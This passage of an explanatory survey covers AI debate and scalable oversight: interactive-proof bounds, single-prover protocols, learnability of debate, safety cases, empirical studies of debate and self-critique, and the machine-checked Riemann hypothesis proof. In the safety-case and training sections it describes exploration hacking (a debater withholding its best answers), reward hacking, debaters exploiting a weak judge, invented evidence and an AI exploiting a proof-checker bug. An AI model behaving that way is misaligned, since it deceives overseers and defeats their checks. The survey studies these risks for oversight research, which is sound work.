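| 30 | 7.4 × 10⁵⁹ | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 9.3 × 10⁵⁰ |

At 15 levels, the tree has nearly as many leaves as a simulation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps. If every vote in it is two to one, Bob needs about a billion draws, which is a lot of computation but possible for a computer. He has no chance if every vote is close, or if the argument is a chain in which every step must hold.

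Stronger evidence at each level helps only up to a point. Even if all 99 papers support a claim that needs a majority, 50 wrong papers would overturn it, so ρ is 99/50, or 1.98. A hundred levels of unanimous votes would still take about 5 × 10²⁹ draws. The 2018 theorem allows the number of rounds to grow polynomially with the question's length, so for most of the problems it covers, ρᵈ is exponential for any fixed ρ above 1. The number of draws stays the same as depth increases only when ρ is exactly 1, as when Alice needs only one true subclaim at each level and can identify it.

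## 2025 to 2026: one prover, structured judgement and strategies that must be learned

The lower bound of October 2026 holds because the checker can learn people's verdicts only by asking for them. If human judgement could be written down as a formula, the judge could catch false claims without Bob. Adi Shamir published a proof in 1992 that a single untrusted prover can convince a weak verifier of the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, a result known as IP = PSPACE.

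### How algebra can replace Bob

In the debate about counting primes, Alice could put her whole error into one half of the range, and the judge needed Bob to say which half. With one prover, the judge instead turns logic into polynomials, which spreads the error out. "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. These expressions give the right truth values when x and y are 0 or 1, and they are also defined for all other numbers.

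Suppose Alice claims that "x or y" is true for all four combinations of x and y, when it is true for only three. In polynomial form, she claims that x + y − xy adds up to 4 over them. The judge asks her for the sum over y alone, as a function of x. The true function is x + 1, which is 1 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 1, for a total of 3. Alice needs a total of 4, so she must give a different function, such as 2x + 1. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so hers is wrong for all but at most one value of x.

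The judge now picks a random value of x from 0 to 100, working modulo 101 to keep the numbers small. If x is 5, Alice has to defend 11 when the true value is 6. The judge then picks a random y, say 7, and works out 5 + 7 − 35 without her help. The probability that she avoids being caught is at most 2/101. A formula with 100 variables would take 100 rounds.

But suppose the formula depends on whether a person would call a clause fair, and x and y are digits in the clause's binary number. In the last step, the judge would need a person's verdict on the clause whose digits are 5 and 7, but no such clause exists. Making up an answer doesn't help, because all the answers have to fit one polynomial.

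A result "relativises" if it still holds when everyone involved can consult the same black box, called an oracle. IP = PSPACE does not relativise, because for a randomly chosen oracle, some problems in PSPACE have no interactive proof with a single prover. The PCP theorem does not relativise either, for a similar reason. It states that one can rewrite any solution to an NP problem so that a checker who reads only a few random bits will probably notice an error. The rewriting spreads each error over the whole text, which again requires the checker's test to be a formula.

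The 2018 debate theorem does relativise. Alice and Bob choose only ordinary zeros and ones, so a person could answer every question that reaches the judge. Bob's choice of the false half replaces the random point. According to Chen and colleagues, the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute holds that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety.

This rule makes sense when the judge is a person. If developers used a reward model with published weights as the judge, the judge would no longer be a black box, and the algebra would work again. But the protocol would then verify only the reward model's judgements, including its mistakes.

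### What a single prover cannot do

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, proved a lower bound on how many questions the verifier must ask the black box when there is no Bob. Their black box is an oracle that gives an independent random answer to every new question. For some t-step computations that consult this oracle, no protocol with one prover lets the verifier ask substantially fewer than t questions. Allowing longer conversations or requiring security only against provers with limited computing power doesn't change this.

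A survey of 1,000 people illustrates the idea of the proof. The task is to find out whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. Suppose it is even, but Alice wants to claim that it is odd. She pretends that one person gave the opposite answer and otherwise follows the honest procedure, so all her messages are what an honest prover would send if that answer were real. A judge who asks ten people has a 1% chance of asking the person whose answer she changed. Cheating takes Alice no more computation than honesty, so limits on her computing power don't protect the judge.

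If Bob has worked out all 1,000 answers, he can point to the false one, and the judge needs to ask only one person. Doubly-efficient debate avoids the theorem this way. Bob still has to check all the answers, but he does it with his model of human judgement.

Barbara and colleagues also cover tasks in which Alice has to supply a solution. For some of these, her messages must be about as long as the solution, even if the verifier is allowed to ask far more than t questions.

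Human judgements are not random, since someone who accepts one clause will probably accept a nearly identical one. The proof also requires a task in which a single changed answer matters, and an oracle whose answers can change one at a time. In July 2026, Chen and colleagues published single-prover protocols for cases where one of these conditions fails.

### Checking a record at random

Chen and colleagues call a task ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the human answers change. If a changed answer leads to different follow-up questions, the answers to those questions don't count as further changes.

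In the simplest protocol for such tasks, Alice carries out the whole task and records every question with its answer. She uses a hash function to condense the record into a short fingerprint, which she sends to the judge. Nobody knows how to find two inputs for which this function gives the same output, so she can't alter the record afterwards. She can still reveal any one entry and show that it belongs to the record.

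Alice then proves that if the recorded answers are right, running the program produces exactly these questions and ends in "yes". She uses Joe Kilian's 1992 method, which relies on the PCP theorem. The theorem applies because the answers are now plain data and no step requires consulting a person.

Finally, the judge draws 2/ε entries at random, puts the same questions to people and rejects Alice's claim if any answer differs. If more than a share ε of her answers are false, the chance that the judge draws none of them is at most

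(1 − ε)^(2/ε) ≤ 1/e² ≈ 13.5%.

If fewer are false, the result is still right because the task is robust. With ε = 1%, the judge needs 200 human answers, whether the task contains ten thousand judgements or ten million. Drawing 460 entries would bring the chance of a miss below 1%.

The definition requires robustness for every possible input, which rules out a plain majority vote. If only 49 of 99 papers support a claim, one false answer gives it a majority. The judge could instead require Alice to show 66 favourable papers. She would then have to falsify at least 17 answers to pass off a minority as a majority, and a dozen random checks would catch her nearly 90% of the time.

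In the three-level tree of such two-to-one votes, the main claim can be false only if about half a percent of the leaves are wrong. The judge then needs about 900 human answers for 99% reliability, compared with 293 in Li and colleagues' debate protocol. Alice also has to answer every leaf, whereas in those 293 debates she answers less than a tenth as many subclaims. If every step in a chain must be right, ε is so small that the judge would have to draw more entries than the chain contains.

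Real tasks may often have a fragile step. In its research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory*, UK AISI expects most practical computations to include at least one. For example, a model may first have to work out what a question means, and a mistake there can ruin everything that follows, however much evidence it gathers later. The judge could check such steps every time, but would need to know which steps are fragile.

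### Provers with unlimited computing power

With unlimited time, Alice could search for two records with the same fingerprint and reveal entries from whichever one suited her. The protocol is therefore secure only against provers that run in polynomial time, a property cryptographers call computational soundness. Statistical soundness means that even a cheating prover with unlimited time will almost certainly fail.

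Chen and colleagues achieve statistical soundness without a hash function. Alice sends checksums of her record, which prevent her from switching between similar records as the judge asks questions. She and the judge then run an "interactive proof of proximity", in which the judge reads only a few entries of the record and rejects it if it is far from every valid record. When some questions depend on earlier answers, they repeat this for each level of follow-up questions.

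People still answer few questions, but the judge's own computation grows in proportion to the product of ε, the number of judgements and the depth of the circuit. For a fixed ε, this computation may be at least as long as the task itself, although a computer can do it.

Any real model has limited time, so computational soundness should be enough if the hash function is secure. But nobody has proved that any hash function is secure, and none can be if P equals NP.

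### A single query at an impossible question

The other approach also works for fragile tasks, but the oracle's answers must be values of a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, so changing one answer requires changing nearly all of them.

Alice fits polynomials G and F so that G(i) is her ith question and F(i) is the answer to it. She commits to both and proves that the program ends in "yes" if these answers are right. The judge picks a random point u, Alice reveals G(u) and F(u), and the judge asks the oracle whether F(u) is its answer to G(u). With a million questions, an oracle of degree 100 and 2¹²⁸ points to choose from, the chance that a false F passes this check is at most about 3 × 10⁻³¹.

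G(u) is almost never a real question, just as there was no clause with the digits 5 and 7, but Chen and colleagues assume that the oracle can answer it anyway. This is possible for a database, because any table of zeros and ones can be extended to a low-degree polynomial. But the value at a random point generally depends on every entry, so someone has to process the entire database to answer one query. No one knows how to extend human judgement in this way. Chen and colleagues present the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

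The table compares their protocols at a fixed level of reliability, leaving out logarithmic factors for the robust tasks. D is the depth of the circuit and L is the number of levels of questions.

| Task | Secure against | Oracle queries | Rounds of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, all questions fixed in advance | Any prover | 1/ε | D |
| Robust, with follow-up questions | Any prover | L/ε | L × D |
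| Robust, with follow-up questions | Polynomial-time provers | 1/ε | Constant |
| Any polynomial-size task, low-degree oracle | Polynomial-time provers | 1 | log n |

### Is the second debater worth having?

Chen and colleagues avoid a second debater because they doubt that debate's assumptions are realistic. They say the two models need the right incentives and equal abilities, and one of them must be truthful. The last requirement particularly worries them because nothing guarantees that refuting a lie is easier than telling it.

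A debate theorist has good answers to part of this. In doubly-efficient debate, an honest player who can carry out the task wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Bob only follows a fixed procedure. Irving and colleagues train a single model to play against itself, so both sides start with equal abilities. The theorems don't assume that either debater is truthful by nature. They show that honesty wins, but training must produce debaters who want to win.

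The objection about incentives is harder to answer. If both copies of a model have an incentive not to mention a flaw, the judge will accept a false claim. A single-prover protocol doesn't rely on Bob to point out flaws, so Alice fails if she cheats, as long as the task is robust and the judge checks enough entries.

In return, the single-prover protocols cover fewer tasks. They exclude fragile tasks when the oracle is a person, and the judge must have a description of the computation in advance. One of the 2023 debate protocols lets Alice supply the plan, but Chen and colleagues leave open how to verify tasks that we don't know how to do. They also have not yet studied which realistic tasks are robust, or whether their protocols would run efficiently in practice.

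### Learning what convinces the judge

An honest strategy is useless if training never finds it. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, argue that research on debate has largely ignored this problem. In their model, the debaters don't know at first which arguments will convince the judge. In each round they receive a question, Alice proposes an answer, they argue, and the judge gives a verdict. Nobody tells them the true answer. Alice makes a mistake whenever her answer is wrong.

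Suppose the same yes-or-no question comes up every day, and Alice has two arguments, one decisive and one weak. If she uses the decisive one, the judge announces the truth whatever Bob replies. If she uses the weak one, the judge announces whichever answer Bob supports. Alice starts with a random answer and a random argument, and changes them only when she loses. If Bob always supports the opposite answer, she tries 1.5 losing combinations on average before finding the winning one. But if Bob always agrees with her, there is a one-in-four chance that she starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument, in which case she wins every day and never learns the right answer.

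Bob might agree with her if he cares only about his worst case. His worst case is that Alice is right every time and he loses every round, so all his strategies look equally good. Lechner and colleagues propose counting only the losses that Bob could have avoided, which they call his regret. They prove that the number of mistakes is at most the debaters' combined regret. In any single round, though, the reply that avoids regret also avoids a loss, so ordinary training on actual verdicts should also move Bob toward replies that avoid regret.

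In another example, Alice and Bob both minimise their worst-case regret, and Alice still fails to learn. The judge reveals the answer to one special question whenever it comes up. The answer to every other question is "no", but each time Alice has to guess which of two arguments will survive Bob's reply. In the worst case, she can't avoid losing half of these debates. Guessing at random on the special question too doesn't make her worst case any worse, so that strategy still counts as optimal. If the special question comes up every day, she keeps getting it wrong half the time. Cooperating debaters remember the first verdict and make at most one mistake.

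This example shows that the worst-case standard is too lenient to guarantee learning. Lechner and colleagues describe it as a case where adversarial debaters cannot learn, but an adversarial Alice who remembers the first verdict meets the same standard, and she too makes at most one mistake.

Cooperation would also be difficult to train. The cooperating debaters try to minimise their true mistakes, but neither they nor the developers can observe these mistakes, so no one can reward the debaters for making fewer. Developers would have to start with models that already try to find the truth, but debate is meant to help produce such models.

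These results count mistakes but not computation. The best cooperative learner in the proof considers every course future debates might take, and the number of possible courses grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Lechner and colleagues mention two earlier papers with efficient strategies for learning to debate, but the debaters in both rely on an oracle to search the space of arguments.

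### When the judge is sometimes wrong

Let d be the number of mistakes that the best cooperating debaters make before they learn the truth from a perfectly reliable judge. (This d is unrelated to depth.) Lechner and colleagues prove that k wrong verdicts can cause on the order of dk mistakes.

In a case with d = 10, the true answer is "yes" if one of 40 arguments convinces the judge, and "no" if none does. The debaters can try two arguments per round, so trying them all takes 20 rounds. If they alternate between answering "yes" and "no" in the meantime, they make ten mistakes. If the judge may wrongly reject the decisive argument up to five times, the debaters have to try every argument six times. That takes 120 rounds and leads to 60 mistakes, so allowing for five wrong verdicts adds 50 mistakes.

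In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels it is predicting, k wrong labels cause only about k mistakes plus smaller terms, so the learner's error rate approaches that of the labels. In debate, the error rate may stay much higher. Lechner and colleagues give a strategy for cooperating debaters that makes at most 16dk mistakes on average. With d = 10 and a judge who errs in 1% of rounds, this limit is 1.6 mistakes per round, so it guarantees nothing.

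Enough errors can even make learning impossible. In one example, the judge reaches the truth after three of the four possible exchanges of arguments. If the debaters argue at random and follow the majority of past verdicts, they make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they play. But if something forces a wrong verdict in a third of the rounds, right and wrong verdicts become equally common, so the debaters can only guess.

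The bound of dk assumes that errors come at the worst possible moments, and occasional random errors would do less harm. But UK AISI warns that people's biases are highly correlated over time and between judges. If people consistently reject a certain kind of sound argument, repeating it won't help.

### Does superhuman ability consist of learned facts?

Lechner and colleagues also doubt that an AI's advantage over people is mainly computational. Under the extended Church–Turing thesis, a standard or quantum computer can efficiently simulate any physical machine. They conclude that no AI is likely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, let alone those of PSPACE. If a system appears to do so, as AlphaFold does in predicting how proteins fold, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature. They therefore want learning to be central to research on scalable oversight.

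This argument needs another premise, because the thesis doesn't settle what computers can do efficiently. Most experts believe that NP-hard problems have no efficient algorithm, but nobody has proved it.

The argument also leaves out the amount of work a model can do. A model that carries out a million easy steps in a minute can do something no person can, even if it has no information that people lack. Doubly-efficient debate deals with this kind of advantage.

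Still, learned knowledge is clearly a large part of models' advantage over people, and it is a problem for debate. Barnes and Christiano pointed out in 2020 that a belief learned from many examples may have no feasible argument behind it. The model of Lechner and colleagues doesn't capture this difficulty, because every true answer in it has, by definition, an argument that Bob cannot refute. Its debaters learn which arguments the judge accepts. A system that predicts a protein's shape from many small regularities may have no such argument for its prediction, and it would take a laboratory experiment to show whether the prediction is right.

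### What the safety case assumes about training

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. UK AISI's 2025 sketch of a safety case based on debate assumes that training brings the debaters close to a global equilibrium, in which neither could gain much by playing differently. The system then makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε of cases. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate from rising, and the developers must show that a system with this error rate cannot cause unacceptable outcomes.

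A debater could prevent training from getting there by exploration hacking, which means withholding its best answers so that training never reinforces them. Suppose a model could win a debate by exposing a certain flaw in contracts but never does so, whichever side it plays. Training can't reward that move because the model never makes it. Something similar can happen without intent, as when Alice kept winning with a wrong answer and never tried another.

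The talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* presents blocking exploration hacking as essentially what it takes to show that training converges. Proofs of efficient convergence exist for convex losses, where every downhill path leads to the best solution, but neural network losses are not convex. UK AISI's research agenda lists finding a debate protocol that prevents exploration hacking as an open problem. One suggestion is to let debaters propose improvements to answers that are correct but suboptimal.

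UK AISI concludes that the argument in its sketch "is not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises safety cases for AI alignment more generally. In safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, but AI researchers mostly write theirs to justify deployment once the system exists. The sketch partly avoids this criticism because it requires training to continue during deployment, but people must therefore keep supplying reliable verdicts.

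Training may also reintroduce the exponential computation that the later protocols try to avoid. In prover-estimator debate, constructing a good estimator (Bob) may take exponential time. UK AISI thinks this is probably unavoidable in general and asks for natural assumptions under which a polynomial-time construction would work.

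## 2022 to 2026: whether real models can find the flaws they need to find

In doubly-efficient debate, an honest Bob redoes Alice's work and points the judge to her first wrong entry. The theorem shows that he can do this with a feasible amount of computation, but not that a trained language model will find the wrong entry, or that a model that detects something wrong with an answer can identify the flaw for the judge. Researchers have measured both abilities since 2022.

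### Knowing that an answer is bad and saying why

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models at OpenAI to criticise short summaries that answer questions about a passage. For example, one answer to a question about a story's setting described a medieval kingdom but omitted that the story takes place in the video game Minecraft. Anyone who has the passage can easily check a critique that points this out.

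They first tested whether such critiques help people. Labellers listed every fault they could find in a summary, either alone or with eight critiques from the model. People had written some of the summaries to contain a flaw that was hard to detect. Labellers found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% with the critiques. The people who planted the flaws judged about the same share of the labellers' objections to be valid in both conditions (73% alone, 71% with help), so the labellers weren't accepting whatever the model offered.

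Saunders and colleagues then compared the flaws a model can detect with those it can put into words. They trained a single model to do both, so a flaw it can detect in one role should be available to it in the other. The model writes two answers to the same question. In one test, it estimates how likely each answer is to contain a flaw, and the researchers keep the answer with the lower estimate. In the other, it writes a critique of each answer, a person judges whether the critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the researchers keep the answer with the less serious flaw. If the first method picks better answers on average, the model has information about quality that its critiques don't convey.

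On summaries, detection picked better answers than critiques did, by about the same margin for small and large models. Detection also did better on 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model must make each variable true or false so that every clause in a list holds. Critiques did better on six-digit addition and reading-comprehension questions.

A wrong solution to a 3-SAT problem always breaks at least one clause, which anyone can find by reading through the list of clauses once. Even with so short a search, the models were worse at naming the broken clause than at detecting that the solution was wrong. Part of the gap between detecting and stating flaws therefore comes from basic weaknesses that better models may overcome. Saunders and colleagues saw signs that the gap shrinks with model size on most of the tasks that a program could score.

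For summaries, they suggest another cause. The model may recognise the style of a labeller whose summaries often contain flaws. It is then right to distrust the summary but has no specific flaw to show a judge, like the physicist in the human debate trials who senses that an approach will go wrong. A Bob who faces an obfuscated argument is also sure that the conclusion is false but can't say where the argument fails. The test can't distinguish these cases. It also slightly favours critiques, because the model can guess at flaws and let the person reject the bad guesses.

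Larger models wrote answers that were harder to fault, but their ability to criticise their own answers improved faster. Saunders and colleagues had no strong reason to think this would always hold. They also trained the models only to imitate human critiques, and they acknowledge that such a model is unlikely to produce a critique that no labeller would have written. Overseeing superhuman work would require such critiques.

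### When the judge only lacks a document

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found that people who could chat with an unreliable model did better than the model alone and better than they did without it. But a lone adviser may mislead people on purpose. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a second adviser helps. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team, and they argued over questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters had the story, while the judge saw only their arguments and short verified quotations. For comparison, the researchers ran "consultancies", in which a single expert argued for an answer that was wrong half the time.

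*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used stories and questions from the same collection, with language models as the debaters. The table shows the percentage of questions that judges got right.

| Study | Debaters | Judges | No expert | One expert | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | not tested | 74 | 84 |
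| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | not tested | 80 | 78 |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Language model | 48 | 54 | 76 |

In a 2023 experiment, judges were no more accurate when GPT-4 debated an opponent than when it was their only adviser, a setup called consultancy. GPT-4 quoted far less evidence than the human debaters did, and judges caught its lies easily even in consultancy. Khan and colleagues had their models draft sixteen versions of each argument and use the most persuasive one. As they made the models more persuasive, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. This is some of the best evidence for the 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

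However, this evidence comes from a setting where honest play takes little work. The stories in the first study average about 6,300 tokens, or word pieces, and both debaters can read all of them. Bob can find a passage that refutes any false claim Alice makes about the plot by reading the story once with care, so she cannot hide a flaw from him. Both papers acknowledge that their experts' only advantage over the judge was access to a document, and that stronger models may instead be better at reasoning.

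Honest debaters often missed the passage anyway. In 46% of the human debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. Khan and colleagues found that human judges most often reached wrong verdicts because the model with the right answer argued weakly, usually by choosing its quotations badly. They concluded that the debaters were limiting the judges' accuracy.

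### When the judge lacks skill

The assumption of unlimited computing power matters more when the judge can see everything and still can't work out the answer. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) separated this situation from one where the judge lacks information, using debates on nine sets of questions. In three, only the debaters had an article containing the answer. In the other six, the judge had the same material as the debaters but was usually a weaker model.

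Debate helped most judges who lacked the article, though giving them the article helped more. Debate was much less helpful on questions without a hidden article. On text questions about mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, GPT-3.5 was somewhat more accurate after a debate than when it answered alone. Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference, and Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better alone. Cutting the debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference.

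Adding an opponent made judges harder to mislead. When a single model chose an answer and argued for it, judges were as easily convinced by wrong answers as by right ones. With an opponent, they rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also some of the right ones. This trade may be worthwhile in training, because a judge who accepts a convincing wrong answer rewards the model for it.

Kenton and colleagues prompted their models to debate but did not train them to win. The theorems apply to debaters who play nearly as well as possible, so weak results from untrained debaters in 2024 don't refute the theorems.

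*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) repeats the comparison with newer models on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposes a solution. A second copy of that model, the critic, decides whether to agree and explains why. A weaker judge with access to the problem and the solution then decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, there is no critic, and the strong model defends its own solution.

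The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising incorrect ones. The table shows the share of problems each model solves by itself and how many percentage points the judge's score changes when a critic takes part.

| Task | Debater | Solves | Judge | Solves | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | 73.7% | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% | +14.0 |
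| Code | gpt-oss-120B | 67.7% | gpt-oss-20B | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% | Qwen3-4B | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.5% | Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.8% | +15.7 |

The second and third rows show no significant benefit, although the debater solves more problems than the judge in both, so being better at solving problems was not enough. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the two pairings where it wasn't, the judge also checked the solution less often after a critic had spoken, and summarised the critic's objection as an opinion instead of testing it.

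When the critic did help, it usually gave the judge something concrete, such as an input on which the program fails. Judges then endorsed 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected hardly any more of the right ones. A failing input is an ideal refutation because the judge can test it without having to find it.

Elasky and colleagues had only five pairings, so they present their condition as a hypothesis. Their experiment also provides little evidence about deep arguments, because a single critique produced nearly all of the benefit and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. Neither these tasks nor those of 2024 needed the many rounds of narrowing that the theoretical protocols rely on.

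### Judges who can't recognise a refutation

Even if Bob finds the flaw, a real judge may not believe him. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) studied judges who start with mistaken beliefs. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about scientific and technological topics such as supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements in three turns of at most 100 words each. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with the wrong belief about the general topic.

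Human judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. With a single adviser, their accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Combining several people's judgements by weighted voting gave the best result, 65.3%, up from 45.8%. Results varied among model judges. In a version without induced beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop may be due to chance.

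Human judges improved, but their final accuracy was low, given that guessing would be right half the time and they had heard a strong model argue for the truth. The debaters didn't need a long search, because the disputed facts are a matter of record. The theorems assume that the judge decides the last small question correctly, whereas these judges ruled on the whole of a short debate. A more structured protocol might do better, but a judge's prior beliefs clearly remain an obstacle after the honest debater has made the case.

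### Training the critic

Developers can also train a model to find flaws. Rewarding a critic only for judging answers correctly won't close the gap that Saunders and colleagues measured, because a critic can correctly judge a proof to be bad and still invent the flaw it reports. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, addresses this problem for written mathematical proofs. A critic model lists a proof's flaws and scores the proof. A second model checks whether those flaws exist and justify the score, and the critic's reward depends partly on this check. A third model learns to write proofs that the critic rates highly.

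This arrangement rewards the critic for stating real flaws as well as for detecting them. It suits competition proofs, which are short enough for a model to read in full. But if the critic cannot locate a proof's flaw, it cannot list that flaw for the second model to check.

Carro and colleagues also review experiments that train models through debate. Arnesen and colleagues found in 2024 that training debaters by self-play makes judges more accurate. In 2026, Wells and colleagues trained debaters with a weaker model as the judge. The debaters became better at mathematical reasoning but also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Another 2026 experiment, led by Kenton, gave the first evidence that training with debate leads to less reward hacking than training on an AI model's ratings without debate. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high reward without doing what its developers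 wanted.

These results matter more for the original proposal than tests of prompted models do, since debate was meant as a training method. They don't show whether an honest debater can counter obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou's small test of prover-estimator debate also left such arguments out. A direct test would be to plant a single flaw in arguments of increasing length, without telling either debater where it is, and record the length at which Bob stops finding it. The experimenters would know the truth, and they could repeat the test with robust arguments.

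### Seventeen million lines that a computer could read

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading that many pages at ten an hour would take one person about twelve years of full-time work.

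Mathematicians could instead rely on Lean's kernel, the core program that accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the kernel had accepted all 175,187 files by the evening of the day Alpöge announced the proof. A second, independently written checker went through the whole exported proof in under 28 minutes.

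The full written argument therefore existed, and a computer checked every step, so a debate would have been pointless. Doubly-efficient debate uses Bob to pick out one step so that a human doesn't have to judge them all. Steps in Lean need no human verdict, and checking all of them takes little enough computer time to be practical. Alice also did the hard part in advance, as in the protocol where she supplies a solution. Finding the argument took months of work with expert guidance.

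Checking millions of steps by machine is only reassuring if the checker can be trusted. An AI system that searches long enough for a proof might find and exploit a bug in Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day by the Lean and Mathlib communities, explains how they ruled this out. Several proof-checking kernels, written by different people in different programming languages, all accepted the proof. Two of these kernels have also been formally proved never to accept a false result, as long as set theory is sound. The groups ran the kernels on an inert copy of the proof so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

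In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran his own checks at the University of Waterloo on five theorems, including a more general version of the hypothesis. He compiled every file and confirmed that the theorems use no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. An independent kernel then checked the 1,484,729 definitions and results they depend on and found no errors.

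On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted it. The first argument someone finds can evidently be much longer than necessary. Li and colleagues' lower bound holds only for a fixed argument, and models may be able to find a shorter argument.

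### The part that people had to judge

A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't check whether the statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that all the points where the zeta function equals zero lie on one line, apart from a known set of "trivial" zeros. A formal version that didn't exclude the trivial zeros would be false. If the formal version included a condition that no number could satisfy, it would be true only because it applied to nothing, and a model could prove it in a few lines.

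People had to rule out such mistakes by reading the definitions. They had a head start, because Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had reported a formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* sixteen months before the proof appeared, so nobody could have adapted it to suit Alpöge's argument. The statement is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in both Lean and number theory have vetted it, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities. Two separate tools then confirmed that the new proof ends in exactly this statement.

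In terms of the theory, almost the entire argument was ordinary computation, and the human-judgement oracle was needed only for questions about a short statement and the definitions behind it. A single mistaken definition could have made the other 17 million lines irrelevant, but the experts could check these questions thoroughly because there were so few.

The checks don't explain the proof. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it is unfinished and rests on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. Mathematicians need such a guide to build on the theorem's ideas, though not to know whether the theorem is true.

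### Work that no program can check

Ordinary mathematical writing is harder to check than a Lean proof but easier to check than a research plan. While the checks on Alpöge's proof were under way, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, written without Lean. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. Models can be useful critics of a long argument even when no program can check it. But a reported gap in a proof is a specific claim that other mathematicians can examine, and we can't tell from this episode how many flaws the models missed.

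Even the standard for judging a summary is uncertain. Saunders and colleagues found that labellers agreed only about 75% of the time on which of two answers was better, and about as often on which of two critiques was more helpful. Labellers found something to criticise in 54% of the model's summaries when working alone, and in 78% when they had the model's critiques. Many of the additional faults were minor, but the difference shows how much a labeller can overlook in a task that takes ten minutes at most. An agent's research project in quantitative social science involves far more choices, and several of them may be defensible.

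Debaters can also make things up when a judge has no way to check their evidence. Khan and colleagues gave judges a tool that marked genuine quotations from the story, and warn that without it a dishonest debater could invent a different plot. They suggest that debates about science could rely on published papers or experimental data, and debates about mathematics on simulators. Such sources would help a judge check a claim such as "most studies support this assumption", but would help much less with a claim that one line of research is more promising than another, if that claim comes from the model's training rather than a source it can quote.

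Developers will also find it hard to tell whether a critic is good enough for such work. Elasky and colleagues recommend checking in advance whether the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and whether the judge will verify what the critic says. They could compare the critic's and judge's ability to recognise wrong answers because a program had scored every solution. To make the same comparison for research judgement, developers would need projects whose quality they already know, and those would tend to be projects that people can evaluate without help. The researchers leave open whether their findings apply in fields where no program can score the answers.

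Long-range plans make the same problem worse, because their outcomes may not be known for years. They may also be hard to decompose. Saunders and colleagues give the example of asking how to solve climate change. To evaluate an answer, a person would need help with complex economic questions, but these may depend on predictions about the effects of climate change. Splitting up the question then becomes circular, and Alice and Bob never reach a claim small enough for the judge to decide.
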